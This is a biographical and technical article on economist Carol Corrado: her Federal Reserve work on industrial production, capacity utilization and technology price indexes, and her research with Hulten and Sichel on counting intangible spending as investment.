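# Carol Corrado: her career and work in economic measurement

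## Education, posts and honors

Carol A. Corrado is an American economist who works on economic measurement, the use of surveys, prices and company records to estimate output, investment and productivity. She spent about 30 years on the staff of the Federal Reserve Board, which governs the US central bank, and became its chief of industrial output. After retiring in 2007, she worked at The Conference Board, a business research and membership organization in New York, and at Georgetown University in Washington. Her widely cited papers with Charles Hulten and Daniel Sichel treat business spending on software, designs, know-how and the like as investment, and her recent work extends that approach to data and AI.

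### Education and the Federal Reserve

Corrado holds a BS in management science from Carnegie Mellon University and a PhD in economics from the University of Pennsylvania. *Carol Corrado*, a biography from Georgetown's Center for Business and Public Policy, lists both degrees without years, as do her other institutional biographies. The dates that circulate online (1965 to 1969 for the first degree, 1970 to 1976 for the doctorate) are unsourced, though plausible, since she was writing papers at the Board by 1978.

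Corrado arrived at the Federal Reserve Board in about 1978, by her own account. She said in November 2023, at the centennial conference of the Board's Division of Research and Statistics, that she had walked through the door 45 years earlier. Her page on RePEc, an online index of economics papers, lists a 1978 staff paper she wrote with William Conrad on revisions to monthly retail sales estimates (*Carol A. Corrado*). Steve Oliner, a former colleague, said when introducing her at the conference that she had served 30 years and retired in 2007, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Research & Statistics Centennial Conference* (2023). Georgetown's "nearly 30 years" is probably closer.

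She also recalled that in her first days there, she was assigned to cover consumption and went through about five years of the *American Economic Review*, flagging relevant articles. One reported that imported cars always made up 10 percent of total car sales, whatever regulators did. When she told Larry Slifman and Steve Roach, who were forecasting car sales, they burst out laughing. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the US national accounts, estimated imported car sales that way, so the pattern was an assumption built into the data. She said graduate school had taught her theories and hypothesis testing, but had never taught her to consider that the data might be wrong.

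Her early papers were mostly about assessing the current state of the economy. They covered personal saving in 1980 and then, in several studies between 1984 and 1988, the use of monthly data in the Board's short-term forecasts. By February 1997 she was signing the Board's articles on industrial production (its monthly measure of real output in manufacturing, mining and utilities), with more in 2001, 2002 and 2003. Her website, *Carol Corrado*, gives her title as chief of industrial output and describes a research program on productivity and technology prices that she managed in that job. None of her public biographies dates the appointment, and the signed articles show only that she was doing this kind of work by early 1997.

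She has since written about the history of the division's statistics. The 2023 talk was based on a long paper on the subject, which the Board later issued as Corrado, Kennickell and Cajner (2025), *Beyond the Streetlight*.

### The Conference Board, Georgetown and advisory work

Zonebourse's *Carol Corrado*, an entry in an investor database, gives the only available date for her move to The Conference Board, January 1, 2008. That date is consistent with a 2007 retirement, but the entry cites no source, and January 1 may have been filled in because only the year was known.

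Her earlier title at The Conference Board was senior advisor and research director in economics, according to *Carol Corrado*, a profile by the Brussels think tank Bruegel. She later became Distinguished Principal Research Fellow, probably after October 2017, because the biography on her own website mentions a prize from that month and still lists her as research director. The Conference Board's *Carol Corrado* now lists her as a former fellow, with a note that the biography is of a "former employee/consultant". Georgetown also describes the fellowship in the past tense, so profiles that still show her in the post are out of date. No leaving date appears to be public.

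At Georgetown she is Senior Policy Scholar at the Center for Business and Public Policy, part of the McDonough School of Business. She held that position alongside the one at The Conference Board for years, and it is now the affiliation on her work. It appears on her May 2025 conference slides, Corrado (2025), *Global INTAN-Invest*, and on the slides for a talk in Philadelphia, Corrado, Bontadini and colleagues (2025), *AI as Innovation in the Method of Innovation*. (The Philadelphia title slide reads "Saturday", January 3, 2025. That day was a Friday, so the talk almost certainly took place in 2026.)

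She is also a senior researcher at LUISS University in Rome, where she works on a project for the World Intellectual Property Organization, the United Nations agency for patents, trademarks and copyright. The project, Global INTAN-Invest, produces quarterly estimates of intangible investment that are comparable across countries. Luiss Business School lists her on the team with her regular co-authors Jonathan Haskel, Cecilia Jona-Lasinio and Massimiliano Iommi. It names Brazil and India as the first emerging economies in the data. The Conference Board's biography also lists a fellowship at the National Institute of Economic and Social Research (NIESR) in the UK, again without dates.

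Three advisory roles recur in her biographies, including NIESR's *Carol Corrado*:

- member of the Technical Advisory Committee of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the US agency responsible for official price, employment and productivity figures;
- member of the executive committee of the Conference on Research in Income and Wealth, at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER);
- chair-elect of the Business and Economics Section of the American Statistical Association.

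The second of these has more than 300 members from universities, think tanks and statistical agencies, and holds an annual conference on economic measurement, according to NBER (2016). Hulten chaired it until Katharine Abraham succeeded him.

None of the biographies gives the terms of these appointments. The Bruegel and NIESR versions omit her 2017 prize, so their wording probably predates it, and "current chair-elect" is not reliable evidence of her position today.

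### Basic concepts

Most of Corrado's honors are for changing statistics that the public sees only as a growth rate in a headline. Understanding those changes requires a few definitions.

The national accounts are the official system of statistics that yields GDP, investment and national income. GDP is the value of final output. Suppose a baker buys $40 of flour and sells $100 of bread. Adding the two sales would count the flour twice, so the accountants subtract the $40 from the baker's sales as *intermediate spending*, a purchase that production uses up. An oven will still be in use next year, so buying one is *investment*, which stays in GDP as final output and adds to the stock of capital.

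The line between intermediate spending and investment is partly a convention, and moving it changes GDP. Suppose a baker pays a designer $10 for a brand that will bring in customers for a decade. If accountants treat the $10 as intermediate spending, they subtract it, and the baker contributes $50 to GDP. If they treat it as investment, the baker contributes $60, so GDP is $10 higher even though no more bread has been baked.

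*Labor productivity* is real (price-adjusted) output per hour worked. *Capital deepening* is growth in the capital available per hour worked. *Total factor productivity* (TFP) is the part of output growth that changes in measured labor and capital do not explain. People often interpret TFP as technical progress, but it also reflects better organization, economies of scale and measurement error.

*Growth accounting* ties these together. It splits growth in output or productivity into the contributions of labor, each kind of capital, and TFP. In the simplest version, with one kind of capital:

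labor productivity growth = (capital's share of income × capital deepening) + TFP growth

Capital's share of income serves as its weight because capital is assumed to earn what it adds to production in competitive markets. If that share is one third, capital deepening of 3 percent a year and TFP growth of 1 percent a year together raise labor productivity by 2 percent a year. One percentage point comes from workers having more equipment and the other from TFP.

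In practice economists run the sum backwards. They measure the 2 percent, estimate capital's contribution at one point, and assign whatever is left to TFP. Any mistake in the other terms therefore ends up in the residual. If capital per hour had really grown by 4.5 percent, because the price statistics had missed how much better computers were getting, then capital contributed a point and a half and TFP only half a point. (That holds output fixed. Computers are also something the economy produces, so better computer prices would raise measured output as well, and the net effect on TFP could go either way.)

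### Honors

The Federal Reserve Board gave Corrado a Special Achievement Award in 1998. Her biographies list the award without explaining what it was for, and no public citation seems to exist.

Corrado received the Julius Shiskin Award in 2003, while she was still at the Board. The Washington Statistical Society established the award in 1980, two years after the death of Shiskin, who had run the Bureau of Labor Statistics and earlier devised a computer method for seasonal adjustment. Corrado's citation, in the American Statistical Association's *Julius Shiskin Award*, lists her "outstanding stewardship of industrial production and capacity measurement", her leadership in measuring productivity and the output and prices of information technology, and her use of disaggregated data in macroeconomic analysis. Susan Offutt of the Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service also received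 the award that year. Several of Corrado's co-authors and co-editors have won it since, including Arthur Kennickell (2007), John Haltiwanger (2013), Julia Lane (2014), Hulten (2022) and Sichel (2025).

Corrado won the Kendrick Prize in 2010, according to her biographies, for "Intangible Capital and U.S. Economic Growth", a paper she wrote with Hulten and Sichel. The prize goes to articles in the *Review of Income and Wealth*, the journal of the International Association for Research in Income and Wealth (IARIW). According to IARIW's *Kendrick Prize*, the association launched the prize in 1990, let it lapse for some years and revived it in 2008. Corrado and her co-authors won in the round for articles published in 2008 and 2009, as did Courtney Coile and Kevin Milligan for a study of household portfolios after retirement. Each paper earned $1,000.

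Corrado shared the Indigo Prize, a new British award whose organizers asked entrants to design a better economic measure for modern economies and explain how it should improve GDP. Press coverage of the result dates from October 25, 2017, according to the University of Manchester's *First winners of Indigo Prize in economics given £135,000 for re-imagining GDP* (2017). Jonathan Haskel led Corrado's team, which also included Kevin Fox, Peter Goodridge, Cecilia Jona-Lasinio, Daniel Sichel and Stian Westlake. Corrado's website correctly describes their essay as the first-place winner but doesn't mention that the organizers split the first and second prizes equally. The team therefore shared £125,000 with Diane Coyle, then at Manchester, as Singleton reported in *Imperial professor awarded prize for new approach to measuring the economy*.

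In one of the two winning entries, Coyle and her co-author Benjamin Mitra-Kahn wanted to replace GDP with a dashboard of six kinds of assets. City AM listed these as physical, natural, human and net financial capital, intellectual property, and a society's institutions and social ties. Haskel, Corrado and the others on their team wanted to keep GDP. Haskel (2018) said "Don't throw away GDP" in *Is the rate of change of GDP the best way to measure economic growth?*, a talk that drew on the team's work.

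Their essay is titled *Improving GDP: Demolishing, Repointing or Extending?* Repointing a wall means renewing the mortar and leaving the bricks in place. The summary in *Featured Research*, on Corrado's website, lists three repairs of this kind. Statisticians would measure intangible and environmental capital, adjust prices for quality so that an improvement in a product counts as a fall in its price, and run online experiments to find out what people would pay for free goods, such as a search engine or a phone map, which have no price for the accounts to record.

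The first two corrections leave the logic of GDP mostly intact, and Corrado had by then been working on intangibles and technology prices for years. Free goods are harder to account for. GDP values things at market prices, which are usually below what the most eager buyers would have paid, while a willingness-to-pay experiment is meant to measure the whole value to the user. Adding the experiment's results directly to GDP would combine two different measures of value.

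The extension is a separate measure of economic well-being alongside GDP. It would combine some components already in the accounts, especially consumption, with leisure and measures of security.

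## Measuring output, capacity and technology prices at the Federal Reserve

Corrado's first research at the Board dealt with the problem that the newest economic data are usually the least reliable. The government publishes an early estimate of each month's retail sales and then revises it as more stores report. Her 1978 paper with William Conrad applied the Kalman filter to those revisions. The filter combines a prediction with a noisy new reading and weights each by its past reliability. If the prediction from earlier sales is 0.4 percent growth this month, the first published estimate is 1.0 percent, and the two have been equally reliable, the filtered estimate is 0.7 percent.

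Her forecasting papers of the 1980s dealt with how to link quarterly gross national product, the headline measure of output at the time, to monthly figures on jobs, sales and production. RePEc lists Mark Greene, Jane Haltmaier and David Reifschneider as her co-authors on this work. She also wrote a 1986 paper alone on estimating GNP month by month.

Corrado had already learned from the imported-car figures to check how a number was made before building a theory on it. That attitude was common in her division. She and her colleagues quote a 1992 paper in which David Wilcox, later the division's director, complained that when economists reject a model, they usually blame the model and rarely look into the data.

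### The industrial production index

The Federal Reserve has published its index of industrial production since 1922, decades before the United States had official inflation-adjusted GNP figures. For some industries, the staff can use physical counts, such as barrels of oil or tons of steel. Many others, such as machinery, had no monthly count, so the staff estimated output from production workers' hours and later corrected the estimates against fuller data from the Census Bureau.

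Hours worked are a poor guide to output when output per hour is changing quickly. Since late 2007 the Board has paid for a quarterly Census Bureau survey of how much of their capacity plants use, and the staff now also use the results to estimate monthly output.

The staff then have to combine the output of different industries. Because tons of steel can't be added to numbers of computers, they weight each industry by its value added, meaning its sales minus the materials and services it bought. For decades they updated the weights only every five years, which caused little error until computer prices began to fall sharply.

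Suppose computers make up 10 percent of output and steel the other 90 percent. Steel output never changes. Computer output doubles every year and computer prices halve, so spending on computers stays the same. With weights from the year before, total output grows 10 percent a year. With weights frozen in the first year, growth is also 10 percent at first, but by the fifth year it is 64 percent, because the index still values each computer at a price that nobody has paid for years. (Real computer prices fell more slowly than this, but the error works the same way.)

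Corrado, Charles Gilbert and Richard Raddock described the switch to annually updated weights in a 1997 article. They also worked out how to keep ratios such as capacity utilization consistent when both output and capacity are calculated this way.

### Capacity utilization

A plant's capacity is the most output it can sustain with its existing equipment and technology, not the most it can produce in a single week. The Fed measures both output and capacity with indexes, and divides output by capacity to get the utilization rate. If an industry's output index is 96 and its capacity index is 120, its utilization rate is 80 percent.

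The Board began publishing utilization figures in the 1960s, when it wanted early warning of inflation in a booming economy. The idea is that when plants are running near capacity, extra demand raises prices more than output. In *Capacity Utilization*, Corrado and Mattey (1997) defended the utilization rate as a useful indicator of inflationary pressure and the business cycle. They argued that foreign trade, new technology and the growth of services had not made it substantially less useful.

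In *Capacity Utilization and Structural Change* (1996), a short article based on his joint work with Corrado, Joe Mattey reported that inflation tended to pick up when manufacturing utilization rose above 82 percent, by about 0.15 percentage points for every point above that level. At 84.5 percent utilization, 3 percent inflation would rise to about 3.4 percent.

That effect is small, and the threshold is imprecise. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 78.5 to 83.5 percent, so a reading of 81 could be above or below the threshold. The rule also failed in 1994, when core inflation (which excludes food and energy) slowed a little even though utilization reached a peak of about 84.5 percent at the end of the year. Mattey pointed out that estimates of the "safe" unemployment rate were just as imprecise. Utilization at least tended to return to the same average, whereas unemployment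 stayed above its postwar mean for thirteen years from 1975, even as inflation surged in the late 1970s.

Other economists had found the utilization rate less useful. In *Assessing the Federal Reserve’s Measures of Capacity and Utilization*, Matthew Shapiro found that high utilization did not signal a limit on future growth and was not associated with higher prices relative to wages. Gittings noted in *Capacity utilization and inflation* (1989) that the strength and timing of the link with inflation varied between industries, which made the economy-wide rate a worse predictor.

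These findings can be reconciled. Shapiro asked whether full factories are themselves the bottleneck that pushes prices up. Mattey conceded that plant-level evidence could neither confirm nor refute that. He argued that factory output moves with demand in the whole economy, so a high utilization rate tends to coincide with tight labor markets. On that reading, the rate is a decent indicator of inflationary pressure, whatever the cause of that pressure.

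### The 1996 productivity puzzle

Utilization averaged 82 percent in the first eight months of 1996, which was neutral by Mattey's rule. The labor market was more worrying because unemployment had fallen to 5.1 percent by August and wages were rising faster. Much of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates, and much of the staff expected inflation to follow.

But inflation wasn't rising, and profits were holding up. Firms that raise wages without raising prices should see their profits shrink unless each hour of work produces more. Official productivity growth was weak, but Alan Greenspan, the Fed's chairman, had distrusted those figures for years. "The data are lousy," he had told the committee the previous December (Anderson and Kliesen, 2010, *FOMC Learning and Productivity Growth (1985-2003)*).

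Greenspan asked Larry Slifman, Corrado's colleague, to find out why profits were so strong. Corrado recalled at the Federal Reserve's 2023 centennial conference that whether there was a "new economy" was not up for discussion. She and Slifman were to break down productivity, costs and profits by industry and by legal form of business. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) didn't publish that breakdown, so they assembled it themselves, calculating the figures for unincorporated businesses by subtracting the corporate figures from the total.

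The first of their two findings concerned the two ways of measuring GDP, which are to add up spending on final output or to add up the incomes earned in producing it, mainly wages and profits. The totals should match but never quite do. In 1993 the spending total was $58 billion higher, but by the second quarter of 1996 the income total was $51 billion higher. Output measured by income had therefore grown faster, and so had productivity, at 1.2 percent a year since 1990 compared with the official 0.9 percent.

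Corrado and colleagues write that the White House's 1997 *Economic Report of the President* put productivity growth from 1994 to 1996 at 1.3 percentage points a year above the official figure. That gap is hard to reconcile with the smaller one implied by the 1996 study. The study's $109 billion swing was about 1.4 percent of GDP, or roughly half a point a year over three years, and perhaps two-thirds of a point measured against business output alone. The White House economists may have used later data, or the 1.3 points may be a total for the period.

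The second finding was that output per hour in unincorporated nonfarm businesses had apparently been falling since the early 1970s, lately by about half a percent a year. Services accounted for nearly half of these businesses' income, and output per hour in legal services had fallen by almost 3 percent a year between 1977 and 1994. This was strange because businesses that get less efficient for twenty years usually go bankrupt, yet the owners' share of income had held steady. According to the data, these businesses had survived by raising their prices much faster than corporations did.

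Corrado and Slifman thought errors in the price statistics were the more likely explanation. Real output is spending divided by a price index, so if the index rises too fast, output and productivity look too low. As a test, they assumed that productivity had stayed flat in the service industries where measured productivity had declined. That assumption alone would have raised productivity growth across the economy by nearly half a percentage point a year and lowered inflation by the same amount.

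Greenspan took these arguments to the committee in September. It left rates unchanged, although financial markets had expected an increase. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee Meeting of September 24, 1996* (1996) call the long decline in noncorporate productivity "implausible". They also give other reasons for waiting, as growth appeared to be slowing and broad measures of inflation were steady or falling. The committee still leaned toward raising rates later, so the productivity study was part of the case for holding off, but probably not all of it.

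### Was Greenspan right for the right reasons?

Janet Yellen, a member of the committee at the time, wrote in *Remembering Greenspan* (Yellen 2026) that she and other colleagues at first found Greenspan's argument difficult to follow. She later came to believe that he was right.

Dean Baker objected in The American Prospect that if official statistics understated productivity growth, they understated economic growth too. The economy's actual growth rate and its sustainable growth rate would both have been higher than people thought, by the same amount. Baker thought the real issue was how far unemployment could fall before inflation accelerated.

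A similar problem applies to the price statistics. Suppose wages rise 4 percent, productivity 1 percent and prices 3 percent. Labor costs per unit of output then rise 3 percent, in line with prices. If the statisticians have overstated inflation by one percentage point, true inflation is 2 percent, productivity growth is 2 percent and unit labor costs rise 2 percent. Costs still rise in line with prices, so firms' margins are the same as before. A bias that had existed since the 1970s therefore could not explain why inflation was so low in 1996.

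The income-side figures were better evidence, since that gap had opened only after 1993 and the profits were part of it. But Anderson and Kliesen read the study as concluding that the data did not support an acceleration in productivity. Corrado and her co-authors write in their history of the division that nobody told the committee the bias in the inflation figures had grown.

Gullickson and Harper (1999), two economists at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, set out rival explanations for the weak services figures in *Bias in Productivity Measurement*. They accepted that bad price indexes were a possible cause. But factories had also been using more temporary workers, who were counted outside manufacturing. That could make manufacturing productivity look higher than it was, even with no error in prices. The overall figures might also be correct.

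The Board's staff were slow to raise their estimate of trend productivity growth. They kept it at around 1 percent a year through 1997, then raised it to 1.5 percent in May 1998 and 1.9 percent in March 1999. According to Anderson and Kliesen's *How Does the FOMC Learn About Economic Revolutions?* (2011), economists now generally date the pickup in growth to about 1995, and revised data eventually confirmed it.

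Greenspan made the right call early, on evidence that only partly supported it. Corrado said in 2023 that he "certainly was right", and that whether it was for the right reasons was "beside the point". That may be true for setting interest rates, but the reasons matter a lot for measurement because they determine which statistics need fixing.

### Matched models and hedonics

The episode helped persuade the Board to spend money on better price data. In 1998 the division's director, Mike Prell, began a wider effort to improve its statistics, and Corrado's section took on technology. The section started with semiconductors, which by 1996 made up more than 3 percent of manufacturing output in the index. The staff bought sales records from private companies, with prices and revenues for individual models of memory chips, processors and PCs.

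Economists turn such records into a quality-adjusted price index in two main ways. A *matched-model* index follows each model from one period to the next and averages the price changes. It compares only identical products, so nobody has to judge how much better a new model is. A *hedonic* index uses a regression to estimate what buyers pay for features such as speed and memory, and measures how the price of a given set of features has changed.

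Most earlier researchers had used hedonic methods for fast-changing products, since a matched-model index seems to ignore the improvement when a better model appears. In a 2003 paper, Ana Aizcorbe, Corrado and Mark Doms examined when the two techniques produce similar results. They do so in a competitive market, where a better new model forces down the prices of the old ones until buyers get the same value for money from each.

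If a chip sells for $100 and a rival brings out one that is 50 percent faster at the same price, buyers who care only about speed will now pay no more than about $67 for the old chip. A matched-model index tracks the old chip's price as it drops from $100 to $67, a fall of 33 percent. A hedonic index tracks the price of a unit of speed, which has also fallen by a third.

If the maker withdraws the old chip on the day the new one arrives, the matched-model index has nothing to compare and misses the whole improvement. The same happens if the old chip stays on sale at $100 and the statistician has only list prices. The data must also be collected often enough to include old models while they are still on the market.

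Corrado and colleagues argue that the condition held when they did the original work, because PC makers were competing hard for customers, AMD had become a serious rival to Intel, and memory chips were a commodity with tiny margins. It no longer held for processors after the mid-2000s, when Intel largely stopped cutting the list prices of older chips. David Byrne, Steve Oliner and Daniel Sichel then built an index from measures of chip performance instead.

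The new prices showed semiconductors getting cheaper much faster from the mid-1990s, a sign that productivity in the industry had picked up. Oliner and Sichel used the prices outside the Board's production index, in the growth accounting that attributed much of the late-1990s productivity revival to information technology. Oliner said at the Federal Reserve's conference that he and Sichel could not have done it without the price work "down the hall".

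### Network equipment, the cloud and digital services

Prices for communications equipment were harder to measure because good data were scarce. Doms and Chris Forman estimated hedonic indexes for office network equipment from the list prices in old Cisco catalogs. Corrado and Byrne later found sources detailed enough for matched-model indexes covering much of the industry, both wired and wireless. They had a working paper by the summer of 2007, the year Corrado retired, and the Board put the results into its production index in 2008.

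Corrado kept working with Byrne after she left the Federal Reserve. She, Byrne and Sichel collected the prices Amazon posted for its cloud services, which let customers rent computing power over the internet. Adjusted for quality, these prices fell between 2009 and 2016 by about 7 percent a year for processing, 11 percent for databases and 17 percent for storage.

Cloud computing also helped to explain why investment in computers had looked so weak after the financial crisis. Shared servers sit idle less often than those used by a single business, so businesses needed fewer of them. But some of the weakness was an error in the national accounts, which missed servers that cloud companies assembled themselves from purchased chips and circuit boards. Byrne, Corrado and Sichel noticed the omission when they examined the industry's purchases of intermediate inputs, and the BEA later addressed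 it.

Byrne and Corrado then studied what households pay for broadband, mobile service, cable television and streaming. They measured the volume of these services directly, using data transmitted, talk time and hours of programming. By this measure, prices fell about 12 percent a year from 1988 to 2018, while official measures showed them rising slightly. Using their index would have lowered measured overall consumer inflation since 2008 by nearly half a percentage point a year, a large difference for a central bank with a 2 percent target.

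This is probably the most debatable of her price indexes. If a family pays the same bill and streams the same shows in higher definition, the price per gigabyte falls sharply, but the family may not be better off in proportion. Still, Corrado and her co-authors say that forthcoming international recommendations for measuring the digital economy include the methods.

The BEA has taken up some of the Board staff's research and passed over the rest:

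| Product | Treatment in the national accounts |
|---|---|
| Wired network equipment | Adopted, without the full research history |
| Wireless transmission equipment | Adopted from 2002; the research index begins in 1986 |
| Cell phones | Adopted |
| Purchased software | BEA updated its method, drawing partly on a review by Byrne and Corrado |
| Satellites, 1963 to 1995 | Not adopted |
| Data storage equipment | Not adopted |
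| PCs | Research price indexes not adopted; staff estimates of depreciation adopted |
| Mainframes, servers and supercomputers, from 1994 | Research price indexes not adopted; staff estimates of mainframe depreciation adopted |

The prices the BEA left out would make technology investment grow faster than the official figures show. Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf used the research prices to test whether such errors explain why US productivity growth slowed after 2004, and found "little evidence" that they do (quoted in Equitable Growth's *Must-read*). To explain the slowdown, the errors would have had to get worse. They were already large in the boom years, when far more of the equipment was made in the United States, so correcting them adds more to growth before 2004 than after it.

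## Counting intangible spending as investment

Better price indexes improve the figures for investment already in the national accounts, but by 2002 Corrado was also asking how much investment the accounts left out. In the 1990s statisticians still treated most business spending on product design, staff training and reorganization as an intermediate cost, like the flour a baker buys. Software began to count as investment only in 1999.

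### The 2002 conference

If information technology had changed how businesses worked, much of their recent investment might be in know-how and organization that the national accounts didn't recognize. In April 2002, Corrado and Daniel Sichel organized a two-day conference on measuring capital at the Federal Reserve Board with John Haltiwanger of the University of Maryland. Greenspan gave the welcoming remarks. The program, NBER's *Measuring Capital in the New Economy* (2002), ended with a roundtable on next steps that included Steven Landefeld of the BEA.

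The speakers disagreed about how to measure intangible capital. Robert Hall of Stanford had used the stock market, reasoning that if a company's securities are worth more than its buildings and equipment, the difference may be intangible capital. But share prices had fallen sharply since 2000, though companies presumably still had the same knowledge. Jason Cummins of the Board used analysts' earnings forecasts instead and got a much smaller figure. Lars Peter Hansen, John Heaton and Nan Li pointed out that share prices also reflect risk. Corrado, Hulten and Sichel ignored the stock market and added up what businesses spent on intangibles.

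Corrado, Haltiwanger and Sichel (2005) wrote in *Introduction to "Measuring Capital in the New Economy"*, the opening chapter of the conference volume, that "no overall consensus emerged". Participants did agree that statistical agencies could put the new estimates in satellite accounts, experimental tables that do not change official GDP.

### What counts as investment

*Measuring Capital and Technology* (Corrado, Hulten and Sichel, 2005) bases its theoretical argument on the idea that people save in order to consume more later. Any use of resources that reduces consumption now to raise it in the future is therefore an investment, whatever form the resulting asset takes. A carmaker that pays engineers to design next year's model gives up current output for future output, just as it does when it builds a factory.

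They sorted intangible spending into three groups and estimated each for 1998 to 2000:

| Group | Examples | Spending per year |
|---|---|---|
| Computerized information | Software, databases | $155 billion |
| Innovative property | Scientific R&D, mineral exploration, film development, architectural designs, new financial products | $425 billion |
| Economic competencies | Brands, staff training, management consulting, managers' time spent on reorganization | $640 billion |

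Business spending on intangibles totaled about $1.2 trillion a year, or 13 percent of GDP. Some of this spending, such as advertising for this week's sale, pays off too quickly to count as investment. Excluding it left roughly $1 trillion, about as much as businesses invested in equipment and structures. The official accounts included only about $205 billion of that, mostly software.

### The expanded accounts

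Leaving out foreign trade, the expanded accounts set the value of output equal to the income earned in producing it:

pC·C + pI·I + pN·N = pL·L + pK·K + pR·R

The left side contains consumption (C), tangible investment (I) and intangible investment (N), each multiplied by its price. The right side contains labor (L), tangible capital (K) and intangible capital (R), each multiplied by what it costs to use for a year. The old accounts had no N or R.

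Suppose an economy has a GDP of 100, of which workers receive 70 and the owners of capital 30. Its businesses also spend 10 on intangibles, which they deduct from profit as a cost. If the accounts treat that 10 as investment instead, profit rises by 10 and GDP becomes 110. Workers still receive 70, but their share of GDP falls from 70 percent to about 64 percent.

Counting intangible spending as investment changes measured growth only if that spending grows at a different rate from the rest of GDP. If GDP is 110, including 10 of intangible spending, and both parts grow 3 percent in real terms, GDP rises to 113.3, still a 3 percent increase. If intangible spending grows 8 percent while the rest grows 3 percent, GDP rises to 113.8, an increase of about 3.5 percent.

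Intangible investment also adds to a stock of capital, which loses value over time:

R(t) = N(t) + (1 − δ) × R(t − 1)

This year's stock is this year's investment plus whatever is left of last year's stock, where δ is the annual rate of depreciation. The growth equation then has a term for intangible capital:

gQ = sL·gL + sK·gK + sR·gR + gA

Here each g is a growth rate, each s is a share of income, and gA is TFP growth, the residual.

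Counting intangibles as investment can change measured TFP growth even when it leaves output growth unchanged. In the example, suppose hours worked grow 1 percent a year while output and both kinds of capital grow 3 percent. Without intangibles, labor contributes 0.7 percentage points and capital 0.9, which leaves 1.4 for TFP. Including intangibles raises capital's share and lowers TFP growth to about 1.3 percent.

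### What the 2009 paper found

Corrado, Hulten and Sichel applied these equations to US data in *Intangible Capital and U.S. Economic Growth* (2009), which won the Kendrick Prize. They estimated intangible investment by nonfarm businesses from 1950 to 2003 and ran the growth accounting for 1973 to 1995 and 1995 to 2003.

The official figures left out an average of $978 billion of investment a year in 2000 to 2003. (The abstract's figure of "as much as $800 billion" may exclude industrial R&D, since spending on it was close to the difference.) Adding the missing investment raised business output 12 percent above the official figure, compared with about 5 percent in the 1950s. The missing capital stock came to $3.1 trillion in 2003. The $3.6 trillion in the paper's conclusion includes software, which the accounts already counted.

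The growth accounts for 1995 to 2003 looked like this, in percentage points a year:

| | No intangibles | Software only, as in official data | All intangibles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor productivity growth | 2.78 | 2.95 | 3.09 |
| Capital deepening | 0.98 | 1.26 | 1.68 |
| Workers' skills and experience | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| TFP | 1.42 | 1.32 | 1.08 |

Productivity growth is nearly the same in the second and third columns, but its sources differ. With all intangibles included, capital deepening accounts for more than half of the growth and TFP for about a third. Some of the growth that had looked unexplained was a return on businesses' deliberate spending.

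Counting intangibles did not explain the productivity revival itself. Growth picked up by about 1.4 points after 1995 with or without them.

When Corrado and colleagues included all intangibles, their estimate of labor's share of income in 2000 to 2003 fell from 70 percent to 60 percent, because the expanded accounts add to profits and leave wages unchanged. The share calculated with intangibles had also been trending downward for five decades, especially since 1980, whereas the share calculated without them looked roughly constant.

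### How solid are the estimates?

The least reliable estimate is probably the one for managers' time. Corrado and colleagues assumed that managers spend one-fifth of their time improving their organizations, a fraction they called "admittedly arbitrary". That time was worth about $210 billion a year in the late 1990s. Assuming one-tenth would give $105 billion, and one-third almost $350 billion. The trend is also uncertain, because the fraction is fixed, so estimated investment grows with executive payroll even if managers spend their time as before.

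Some evidence on advertising came from a study of 20 industries, which suggested that more than half of advertising spending has effects lasting over a year, and perhaps a third has effects lasting over three years. Corrado and her coauthors counted about 60 percent of it as investment in their 2009 paper. Other researchers had argued for counting none of it, or nearly all.

If two soft-drink companies advertise heavily to take customers from each other, each may own a valuable brand while consumers get nothing extra. Corrado and colleagues acknowledged that advertising mostly aims to win market share from competitors, but replied that companies need it to develop and maintain brands. That is a good reason for a company to call advertising an investment, but it's less convincing for a whole economy, especially under a rule that defines investment by future consumption.

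Depreciation rates were partly guesses too. The 2009 paper used 20 percent a year for R&D, 60 percent for brands, and 40 percent, simply the average of the other two, for training and organization. NBER's *The Value of Intangible Capital* explains that better figures are hard to get because there are few resale markets to show what a used intangible asset is worth.

The depreciation rate makes a large difference to the capital stock. A business that spends $10 million a year on intangibles ends up with $50 million of capital if the rate is 20 percent, but only $25 million if it is 40 percent. In either case, once the stock stops growing, all of the spending replaces capital that has worn out. Counting the spending as investment then raises GDP by $10 million a year but leaves output net of depreciation unchanged.

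The choice of price index matters most for growth. Corporate reorganization has no obvious unit, so nobody knows how its price has changed. In the 2005 paper, counting intangibles added 0.25 percentage points a year to output growth from 1995 to 2002 when the spending was deflated by general business prices, but only 0.01 points when it was deflated by employment costs.

In 2009, Corrado and colleagues defended using general business prices to deflate intangible spending. Using wages instead assumes that labor alone produces intangibles and never gets more efficient at it, which they considered "extremely implausible". They're right, but that doesn't mean the price of R&D moves with the price of the average business product, and they described their choice as a placeholder. The drop in labor's share is more robust because it compares dollar amounts in the same year, so it depends on which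 spending counts as investment but not on the deflator or the depreciation rates.

Edward Prescott, who discussed the 2005 paper at the conference, thought its estimates were too low. He put on-the-job training at about 7.5 percent of GDP, compared with the paper's 1.2 percent. Even so, he wanted official accounts to include only intangibles with market prices, because he worried that politicians would stretch the definition of investment to make the economy look better.

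Corrado and her coauthors replied that how hard something is to measure has no bearing on whether it is capital. Companies also build some of their own structures, with no market transaction to record, and they buy many intangibles, such as patents and consulting, on the open market. Leaving an asset out means valuing it at zero, which is also an estimate and usually a bad one. This answers the objection that intangibles don't belong in the accounts, but not Prescott's concern about who would choose the assumptions.

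### Extending the method to Europe and Japan

Corrado extended this work to other countries with Jonathan Haskel of Imperial College London, Cecilia Jona-Lasinio of LUISS, and Massimiliano Iommi of Italy's national statistical institute. They started the INTAN-Invest database in 2012 as an unfunded collaboration. Their first harmonized study, *Intangible Capital and Growth in Advanced Economies*, covered the 27 countries then in the European Union, plus Norway and the United States, from 1995 to 2009, and included growth accounts for 14 of them.

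The European Commission funds the successor, EUKLEMS & INTANProd, which combines the intangible estimates with an older database on productivity by industry. It covers the 27 current EU members, Britain, the United States and Japan, with data on up to 40 industries from 1995 to 2020. Japanese researchers supply the figures for Japan.

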